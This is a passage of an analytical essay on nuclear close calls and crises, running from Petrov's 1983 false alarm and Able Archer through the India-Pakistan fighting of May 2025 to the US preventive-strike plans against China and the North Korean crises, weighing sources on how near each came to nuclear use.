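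Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and the system could not detect any missile trails. He reported it as a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later explained that sunlight reflected from the Earth could cause a false reading when the satellite was at a certain angle.

A post on Arms Control Wonk (2019) stresses that if Petrov had reported an attack, the report would have gone to members of the Politburo, including the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who were convinced that Reagan meant to fight and win a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues, however, allow that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. They also cite General Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Soviet nuclear command, who said that the system was unreliable and gave frequent alarms. Commanders who had seen several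 false warnings had reason to distrust another.

Soviet ground radars provided a further check, but they could detect a land-based missile only in the later part of its roughly half-hour flight from the United States. Leaders who waited for the radars would have had perhaps ten minutes left to decide. Petrov was therefore probably not the last barrier to war, although he is often described that way. His report spared his superiors from having to decide under that pressure when they were inclined to believe the worst.

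### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised ordering a nuclear attack to halt a Soviet advance in Europe. Soviet leaders were already nervous because the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet territory. Under Operation RYAN, Soviet intelligence was also asking agents abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet planners thought that NATO might disguise one as an exercise.

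Lewis and colleagues describe several features of Able Archer that could have looked like those signs. In a preceding exercise, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. NATO commands moved to their wartime headquarters, staff tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some of them called bomber flights "strikes". On 8 and 9 November, Moscow wrongly told its intelligence officers in London that American bases had gone on alert. There are indications that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, moved into a wartime bunker and raised the readiness of some forces. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had worried beforehand about how such a realistic drill would look to Moscow, and Reagan withdrew from it as a result.

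On this reading, the Soviet leadership feared an attack and might have struck first. A board of US presidential advisers largely accepted the fear as genuine in a 1990 report that stayed secret for 25 years. The historian Simon Miles rejects the whole account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In the archives of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies, he found that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Pact officials had watched the exercise calmly. American intelligence analysts had similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

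Miles's argument about Soviet intentions is the stronger one. No published document shows a Soviet leader proposing a pre-emptive strike that week, and a cautious general staff would raise the readiness of some forces during a rival's nuclear exercise. But many Soviet records remain closed, and some Soviet forces did go on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence general in Germany, noticed Soviet air units preparing and advised against raising the Western alert in response. If he had recommended raising it, each side would have had accurate reports that the other was getting ready for war.

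### The Norwegian rocket

False alarms continued after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. On radar, the rocket resembled a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian officers had long feared that an attack would begin with a single such missile, exploding at high altitude to blind their radars before the main salvo.

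The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch was switched on. Within minutes the radar crews could tell that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

Baum and colleagues write that the incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons", which is probably too strong. The alarm concerned one rocket, at a time of good relations with Washington, and the radars that detected the rocket also showed that the alarm was false. No evidence has emerged that Yeltsin considered firing. He was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to present himself as fully in command. Still, this is the only alarm described here that certainly reached a head of state, and it arose because somebody failed to forward a letter.

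### Autumn 2022

The most serious recent scare arose from the war in Ukraine rather than from faulty equipment. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces routed the Russian army near Kharkiv, and a second offensive threatened the Russian troops around Kherson, north of Crimea. President Vladimir Putin said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing, and then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. American intelligence learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a battlefield nuclear weapon. In October Russia's defence minister accused Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", and Western governments suspected that he was creating a pretext.

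During Ukraine's 2022 offensive, Bunn reports, the American estimate was that Russia had even odds of using nuclear weapons if the offensive threatened Crimea. President Joe Biden said that the world had not faced such a prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis. His government privately warned Moscow of the consequences of using nuclear weapons, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke publicly against nuclear threats. In November the Russian army withdrew across the Dnipro river in good order, and the Ukrainians did not reach Crimea.

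The estimate applied only if the offensive threatened Crimea, so the overall chance of nuclear use was lower. If the offensive had a one in five chance of threatening Crimea (an invented figure), the overall chance was about 10 per cent. Officials also said at the time that they saw no sign of Russia preparing its weapons for use. Sceptics think the threats were meant to frighten the West out of arming Ukraine, and they can point to 2024, when Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region and Putin did not use nuclear weapons. But losing some border villages is less serious for a Russian government than losing Crimea or an army, so we cannot tell from Kursk what Putin would have done in 2022.

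Putin would have made a deliberate choice over days or weeks, whereas the Soviet leaders of 1983 would have had minutes. A single battlefield weapon would have killed far fewer than the 10 million people that define a catastrophe here, so the estimate is relevant to that threshold only because the war might then have spread to Russia and NATO.

### Luck or working safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They think individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying their instructions, and that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than most people had thought. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, looked at 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none came near to nuclear war and that the people in charge of the weapons were almost always careful. Gavin takes a middle position, that the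 last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban crisis.

Both sides agree that people behaved prudently. They disagree about whether it was luck that prudent people were there, and whether anything would have stopped a less prudent one. A case described by Lewis and colleagues offers a test. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence officer in Moscow who received them, guessed that the Soviets had broken Penkovsky's codes and did not report the warning, as he was required to. The signal also reached an American officer, who followed the rules and passed it on. His superiors checked further, and the affair ended with Moscow expelling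 an American diplomat. Cowell judged well, but his disobedience was not what prevented a war, since the American report of the same signal did not lead to one.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 went to large organisations that could check other sensors, so Tertrais's confidence seems mostly justified in those cases. The submarine B-59 had no second sensor and no link to Moscow, so if Savitsky did give the order, only the few officers around him could have stopped it. That case and the case of the F-102 pilots, who controlled their own nuclear missiles, are the best evidence that luck played a part.

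The absence of war can't settle the question. If each of the nine superpower cases on the Chatham House list had carried a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all nine would have been 91 per cent. At 1 in 20 each, it would still have been 63 per cent. Avoiding war only begins to look surprising at around 1 in 4 each, where the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The most alarming descriptions of these incidents therefore can't all be right, but the risk could still have been higher than any government would knowingly accept.

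### Launch on warning

The alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 were dangerous because both superpowers had prepared to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads landed. Such plans exist because an enemy can find and destroy missiles in fixed silos, and a leader who waits for the first explosion may lose them. The leader must therefore decide within the flight time of the attack, less the minutes needed to detect it, assess it and send orders. Missiles from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

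This pressure requires two large arsenals, one with missiles ready to fire immediately and the other with enough accurate warheads to destroy most of them. These four cases therefore fit Perrow's theory better than the idea that accidents come from inexperienced owners.

Missile submarines reduce the pressure to launch quickly, because an attacker cannot find them all and a president who doubts a warning can wait and still be able to retaliate. That may help explain why none of the alarms led to an order to fire. The submarines also make launch on warning harder to justify, though its defenders reply that vulnerable missiles that cannot be fired in time would encourage the attack they are meant to deter.

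The other cases are less specific to superpowers. The danger on B-59 and over Alaska was that junior officers had physical control of nuclear weapons during a crisis. In 2022, it was that a nuclear-armed government faced defeat in a conventional war. A state with 50 warheads could get into either situation, though many more weapons might follow the first one if a superpower were involved.

### After New START

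New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, and notices when either side moved or changed its forces. Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though Russia said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for one more year, but no binding agreement followed.

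The treaty's expiry did not by itself make either country more likely to attack, but both have far more usable warheads than the treaty allowed them to deploy, and both can load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Doing so would put more of the other side's silos at risk and give that side more reason to launch on warning. Without inspections, each government has to rely on satellites and spies to learn whether the other is doing this, and military planners who are unsure tend to assume the higher warhead count.

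Some precautions against error outlived New START. Washington and Moscow have had an emergency communications link since 1963, and when Russia suspended the treaty, it said it would keep announcing its long-range missile tests under a 1988 agreement. Such notices reduce the risk of a false alarm only if they reach radar operators, and in January 1995 a launch notice did not reach them.

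## India and Pakistan: crises from 1990 to the conflict of May 2025

The superpowers' close calls were mostly false alarms between governments that were not fighting each other, whereas India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly. Both have claimed all of Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. Each holds part of it, and a ceasefire line called the Line of Control divides their armies there. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal. Since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, they have had six more crises, five of which began when militants attacked Indians and India blamed groups based in Pakistan.

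### From 1990 to 2019

Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, reviews the crises since 1998 in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. He takes India's side on who caused them but reports the nuclear signals of both governments.

| Crisis | Trigger | Highest military step | Nuclear signals | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Uprising in Indian-held Kashmir | Troop movements | Disputed reports that Pakistan readied a weapon | An American envoy visited both capitals |
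| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani soldiers seized heights on the Indian side of the line | Ground war, with Indian air strikes on India's own side | A Pakistani threat to use "any weapon" | Pakistan withdrew under American pressure |
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament | Nearly a million soldiers mobilised | Missile tests and public warnings | Pakistan promised to stop militants crossing |
| 2008 | Attack on Mumbai that killed 174 | None | Almost none | Pakistan arrested leaders of the group responsible |
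| 2016 | Attack on an army camp at Uri | Indian raids across the line | None | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | Car bomb at Pulwama | Air attacks by both sides | Pakistan publicised a meeting of its nuclear command | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot |

The nuclear danger is least certain in the 1990 crisis. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both countries, and the journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that Pakistan had prepared a nuclear weapon for use. American diplomats serving in the region at the time said they knew of no good evidence that it had.

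Pakistan's army crossed the Line of Control at Kargil a few months after the two countries' prime ministers had met in Lahore to improve relations. The generals had not fully briefed their prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. This is close to what Sagan's theory predicts for a state dominated by its army. India's conduct fits Waltz's theory better, since its air force bombed the intruders but had orders not to cross the line. American intelligence reportedly saw Pakistan preparing to deploy nuclear weapons, but the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied that it had done so.

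In the 2001–02 standoff, India needed more than a month to mobilise. Pakistan had shorter distances to cover and was ready first, so India lost the chance to make a quick punitive attack. India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, said later that he had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, though he doubted it would actually use them. Afterwards Indian strategists discussed "Cold Start", a plan for smaller forces to make shallow attacks within days. Indian officials said they had never adopted it, but Pakistan used it to justify the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

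### Two doctrines that fit badly together

India says it will not use nuclear weapons first, but in 2003 it reserved the right to use them in response to a chemical or biological attack. In 2016 its defence minister said India should not feel "bound" by the no-first-use policy, though he called this his own opinion.

Pakistan has never formally declared a nuclear doctrine. Its officials speak of "full spectrum deterrence", which means threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to conventional as well as nuclear attacks, because India's conventional forces are stronger. According to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?*, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the body that manages the arsenal, set out four red lines in 2001: major loss of territory, destruction of key military assets, economic strangulation and political destabilisation.

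Pakistan would most plausibly use nuclear weapons first by firing a short-range missile at Indian troops who had broken through on Pakistani soil. India's stated policy is to answer any nuclear attack, including one with battlefield weapons, with massive retaliation. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, calls limited nuclear war between the two countries "a dangerous illusion" in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*. India might hold back from so drastic a response, but a Pakistani commander who counted on that would be taking an enormous risk.

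### The missile of March 2022

In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It flew 124 kilometres into the country and crashed, reportedly damaging civilian property. Pakistan complained that India went two days without using the military hotline or making a public statement. India later sacked three air force officers.

This is the kind of accident Sagan feared from newer nuclear states. The BBC describes the missile as nuclear-capable, and Pakistan had only minutes to judge it. But a single missile in peacetime did not look like a first strike, just as five missiles had not looked like one to Petrov in 1983. In May 2025 India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan on purpose, so a stray one would have been much harder to dismiss.

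### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen singled out Hindu men. A group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and then retracted the claim. India linked the group to Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based organisation behind the Mumbai attack, and accused Pakistan of sponsoring it. Pakistan called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to take part in an investigation, but India refused the offer. India released little evidence, but most governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's record of supporting such groups.

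The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries since 1960 and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the American political scientist Christopher Clary sorted evidence from claims about the fighting that followed. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. India had not struck so deep in Pakistani Punjab since 1971. It avoided military targets and says it told Pakistan that it would stop if Pakistan did. Pakistan says the strikes killed 40 civilians. India says they killed more than 100 terrorists, which is unlikely because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been clearing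 people out of possible targets.

Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets that night. The Stimson Center account finds evidence for up to four. India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, admitted at the end of the month that India had lost aircraft but rejected the figure of six.

India says Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan denied attacking until the last night of the conflict, although there is ample evidence that Indian air defences fired at something. In the morning India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence radars and said it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw a second unprovoked attack, this time reaching Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities. Both sides seem to have repeated the exchange the following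 night. Meanwhile, shelling along the Line of Control killed more people than the drones did. It caused more than 50 deaths over the four days, out of a total that appears to be below 200.

The fighting peaked on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India for the first time, and India apparently intercepted one about 130 kilometres from the border. India hit at least 11 military sites with cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. One was the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, and the explosions there woke people in the capital, Islamabad. It is still unclear which side escalated first that night. Satellite images confirm strikes on most of the Pakistani air bases that India named. Pakistan claimed major damage to Indian bases, but Clary found no images showing it. India acknowledged limited damage at four places.

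On the afternoon of 10 May, the two countries' directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop fighting. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did.

### What the nuclear signals meant

The most overt nuclear signal came at about 7.30 on the last morning, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees decisions on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The announcement may have been meant for Washington as much as for Delhi. Sood considers it the only nuclear gesture of the conflict.

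American officials had become alarmed by 9 May, for reasons they have not made public. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". Around noon the next day, Washington time, he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation, after what CNN described as "alarming intelligence". He called about five hours before India struck Nur Khan, so the strike cannot have caused the initial alarm, although some reports suggested it did. American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing conventional missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces, but nobody has published evidence of either.

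The strike on Nur Khan still worried people, because the base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told her that India had not meant to attack a nuclear facility, but she considers the strike the conflict's most significant risk of inadvertent escalation, because Pakistan could have interpreted it as the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

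In May 2025 there was almost no evidence for a rumour that India had also bombed a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base, and the Indian air force denied it. In August 2026, Chauhan said that an Indian drone searching for radars at Sargodha had run out of endurance and unintentionally hit a hill there. Sushant Singh, who reports this in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026), does not claim that the drone struck a nuclear store. But Pakistan had to work out what the explosion meant while other attacks continued.

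Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. Both countries kept this promise in 2025, but it does not cover air bases, even when nuclear-capable aircraft or nuclear planners are nearby.

### Is each crisis more dangerous than the last?

India has gone further each time it has used force. In 1999 it kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. It sent soldiers across in 2016, bombed a target outside Kashmir in 2019, and fired missiles at air bases across Pakistan in 2025. One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". Missiles take only minutes to arrive, and Pakistan plans to use nuclear weapons if it is losing a conventional war.

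Krepon (2015), in *The Next War or the Last War in South Asia?*, imagined a crisis in which, after a terrorist attack, Pakistan moves Nasr missiles towards the front and India orders a military response. A nuclear explosion follows on Pakistani soil, perhaps because an Indian air strike has hit a Nasr battery.

India responded with force in 2025 but did not send an army into Pakistan. Clary told the BBC that the nuclear danger stays relatively small without major ground combat, because in a ground war a commander may have to use a nuclear weapon or lose it to advancing troops. By that standard, the 2002 standoff was probably more dangerous than the 2025 missile exchanges, even though India did not cross the border in 2002. Kargil also killed several times as many people as the fighting in 2025. The trend has been toward deeper strikes, but a deep strike does not necessarily bring Pakistan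 closer to one of Kidwai's red lines.

Some Indian diplomats think outsiders have long exaggerated the danger. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state in 2019, wrote in his memoir that an Indian counterpart woke him, fearing that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. He said American diplomats needed several hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, replied in his own memoir that Pompeo had overstated both the nuclear risk and the American role in calming the crisis. Sood takes a similar view of the crises since 1999 and thinks leaders on both sides contained them rather skillfully.

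None of these witnesses is neutral. Pompeo's story makes American diplomacy look indispensable. Indian diplomats have a reason to play down nuclear danger, because India wants to settle its disputes with Pakistan without outsiders. Pakistan often wants outsiders involved, so it has a reason to play the danger up. Sood writes that officials from both countries raised nuclear fears with the Americans in 2019, and that this got Washington's attention. If they were bluffing, Bisaria is probably right that no deliberate attack was near. But such bluffs are also dangerous, because the other side has to decide quickly whether the preparations are real.

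Nor do six crises without nuclear use show that the risk was small, any more than the superpowers' record does.

The stronger case is that India and Pakistan have shown restraint about deliberate nuclear use. The public evidence that either government prepared to use a nuclear weapon comes mainly from American accounts of the 1999 and 2019 crises, which people on both sides dispute. The worry about mistakes is better founded. Deep conventional strikes bring more explosions near nuclear forces, and the drone at Sargodha shows that the attacker does not always choose where they happen. Storing warheads apart from launchers has given both countries some protection, but newer weapons weaken it. India is developing sealed launch canisters so that it can deploy its missiles faster, and it has commissioned at least two ballistic-missile submarines, which would have to carry their warheads on a nuclear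 patrol.

### How much depends on Washington

American officials tried to calm all of these crises except the one in 2016. In 1999 President Bill Clinton refused Sharif's appeal for support and told him to withdraw. In 2002 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, persuaded Musharraf to promise to stop militants crossing into Indian Kashmir, and took that promise to Delhi. On the morning of 10 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and Pakistan seems to have agreed during that call or soon afterwards to seek a ceasefire.

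The 2025 ceasefire seems to have resulted from both Indian military pressure and American persuasion, and the Stimson Center account credits both. India insists that the agreement was bilateral and that Pakistan asked for it, which is partly true. India had been saying since 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did. On the morning of the ceasefire, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart at 9.15 Indian time, and the two men later settled the terms themselves. But the Indian officer did not take the first call, and by the time they spoke, Rubio had also talked to India's foreign minister. Rubio had offered Pakistan help in starting talks with India as well, which Pakistan could present as a gain from stopping.

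It is less clear how well the two countries could have contained the conflict without outside help. McClafferty's interviewees said that the military hotline stayed in use throughout, but Singh reports that it was disrupted at critical moments. In 2016 the two countries managed alone only because Pakistan could deny that a night raid had taken place, which would not have been possible with the 2025 missile strikes on its air bases.

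Relying on Washington has drawbacks. Sood thinks Pakistan raises nuclear fears partly to bring the Americans in, so each successful intervention gives it a reason to raise them again. The United States also has its own priorities. In 2002 it wanted Pakistani troops on the Afghan border to help fight al-Qaeda, and in 2025 it meant to stay out until it received the intelligence of 9 May. This complicates the comparison between superpowers and proliferators, because American diplomacy has probably made a war between India and Pakistan less likely. If Washington were distracted or one side stopped trusting it, that war could become more likely.

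### How a next conflict would differ

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India had only paused its operation, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. India's next response could therefore begin with Pakistani military targets, which its first strikes in 2025 avoided. Pakistan says its counterstrikes proved that its deterrent works. Leaders who have told their voters that they won will find it hard to respond with less force in the next crisis.

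Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) collected assessments made a year after the fighting. Elizabeth Threlkeld, an American specialist on South Asia, expects "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains". She thinks there may be less pressure for deliberate nuclear use but a greater risk of inadvertent escalation. Pakistan's new army rocket command, announced in August 2025, illustrates both possibilities. More conventional missiles give Pakistan a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons, but they would also give India more launches to interpret in a crisis.

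Threlkeld also doubts that Washington could calm a faster conflict, given its friction with Delhi. Trump's repeated claims to have brokered the ceasefire have annoyed India, while Pakistan has grown closer to the United States and helped mediate US talks with Iran. China may also be more deeply involved. Sood cites early assessments that China gave Pakistan real-time information during the fighting of May 2025.

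Water is a slower danger. About 80 per cent of Pakistan's agriculture depends on the Indus basin, so a serious cut in the flow could cross Kidwai's red line of economic strangulation. India does not yet have the dams to hold back much of the water, but it could build them.

In October 2026 Singh wrote in Global Southasia that both militaries had left the conflict believing they had total control over escalation. In November the Pakistani commentator Munir Akram argued in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that India was still creating conditions that could trigger another war. Akram is partisan, but Modi has publicly committed India to answering the next terrorist attack with force, and militants in Kashmir could test that commitment at any time.

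## North Korea, China and Iran: crises over new nuclear programmes

Both countries have had nuclear weapons in every crisis between India and Pakistan since 1998. A different kind of crisis begins when a stronger nuclear power considers a preventive attack, which would destroy a rival's nuclear programme before the rival has a usable arsenal. The United States considered preventive attacks on China in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites in 1969. The United States also considered a preventive attack on North Korea in 1994, and it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

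### American plans against China, 1963–64

Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. A second Taiwan crisis in 1958 and American nuclear deployments on the island strengthened his resolve, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). State Department planners recognised this motive, writing in October 1963 that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent, the National Security Archive reports.

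President Kennedy was much more alarmed than his planners. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised that overt force was unrealistic, since China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under pressure. Kennedy hoped the Soviets would join in, but they refused.

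Burr and Richelson show that US officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government, though no known document shows a president close to ordering either. This went further than Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy later suggested when he dismissed it all as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed study of an attack on China's nuclear sites. He thought an attack might remove India's immediate reason for wanting a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might have missed some of the sites, and China would probably rebuild underground, so an attack would delay its programme by four or five years. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

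The intelligence was worse than Johnson feared. The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought it had found the reactor at Baotou. But the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought was unfinished and might never work. A raid on Baotou would have left that plant intact.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear sites. He was campaigning as the peace candidate, so the study may not have been the reason for his decision. China tested its first bomb a month later.

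### Soviet threats in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and killed dozens of them. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces near China. Soviet leaders saw the ambush only as aggression and fought back two weeks later. They then combined offers to negotiate with hints that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites.

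Chinese leaders dismissed the first hints of a Soviet attack. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities, and on 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

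The State Department told President Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike was well below 50%. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, disagreed, saying that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr (2001), who published the American documents, does not settle whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan or trying to intimidate China.

If Moscow meant to intimidate Beijing, it succeeded. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments, and within weeks Beijing agreed to talks. Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, which means using a nuclear threat to make a state act rather than refrain from acting. But Mao and Lin Biao, his designated successor, then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October the leadership had fled Beijing, and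 on 18 October China put its rudimentary nuclear forces on full alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only such alert in China's history. Gerson thinks China's reaction almost certainly went beyond what Moscow had intended.

### What China's later conduct shows

Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable", while State Department and CIA analysts expected it to be cautious. Burr and Richelson judge that the analysts' forecast was far more accurate. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Robert Johnson's office expected the same military problems as before, including "relatively low-level border wars".

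China's ambush of Soviet troops at Zhenbao in March 1969 complicates this verdict. One State Department report had predicted that a nuclear-armed China would "eschew rash military actions", but attacking a superpower's troops less than five years after its first test was rash. Gerson finds, though, that the bomb made China neither bolder nor more careful in this case. China had fought limited wars before 1964 and fought another against Vietnam in 1979. On the day of its first test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. The worst fears about its behaviour were wrong, but its record is also poor evidence for Waltz's view that the bomb makes states cautious.

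The alarmists were more accurate about the effect on other countries. CIA analysts had warned in 1961 that states might seek the bomb to match a rival. India tested a device ten years after China did, and Pakistan built a bomb to counter India, although Japan never built one. Some American officials were prepared to speed up this spread. In 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested helping India to test a bomb before China could. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea because he thought helping other countries get the bomb would be irreversible.

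### North Korea's crises of 1994 and 2017

China had broken no treaty in 1964, but North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and UN inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In May 1994 it began unloading its reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

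William Perry, the US defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with conventional precision weapons. He and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they were highly confident the attack would succeed without spreading radioactivity, but that it could well have started a war. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Commanders told President Clinton that a war might kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days.

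On 16 June Clinton was considering reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, would freeze the programme. Sending reinforcements would itself have been risky, because North Korea might have taken them for an invasion force and attacked before they arrived.

The agreement that followed froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, using equipment supplied partly by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

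By 2017 the United States was trying to stop North Korea from completing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to American cities. North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles in July. In August President Trump promised "fire and fury" if it kept threatening the United States, and the North Korean army said it was preparing a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. In September North Korea tested its most powerful bomb, and Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country.

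Some of this was for show. The US secretaries of state and defence wrote in August that they did not seek to overthrow the North Korean government, and Trump met Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, in Singapore in June 2018. But officials discussed a limited strike, and Victor Cha, the expected American ambassador to Seoul, lost the post after objecting to it. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Trump drafted a tweet ordering the families of American troops out of South Korea. His aides had heard that North Korea would take an evacuation as a sign of imminent attack, and he never sent it.

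### The false alert in Hawaii

At 8.07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise, which he said he mistook for a real attack. The exercise recording had included the same phrase, although it also repeated the word "exercise". US Pacific Command knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, longer than the 20 minutes or so that a missile from North Korea would have taken to land.

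This alarm was less dangerous than the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because it began in a civilian agency with no role in launching nuclear weapons. Its possible effect on Pyongyang is more worrying. North Korea has few means of seeing what American forces are doing, and a government that already expected an attack could have mistaken a rush to the shelters for preparation for war. There is no sign that North Korea reacted. Three days later Japan's public broadcaster also sent out a false missile warning, which it corrected within five minutes.

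### North Korea's law and arsenal

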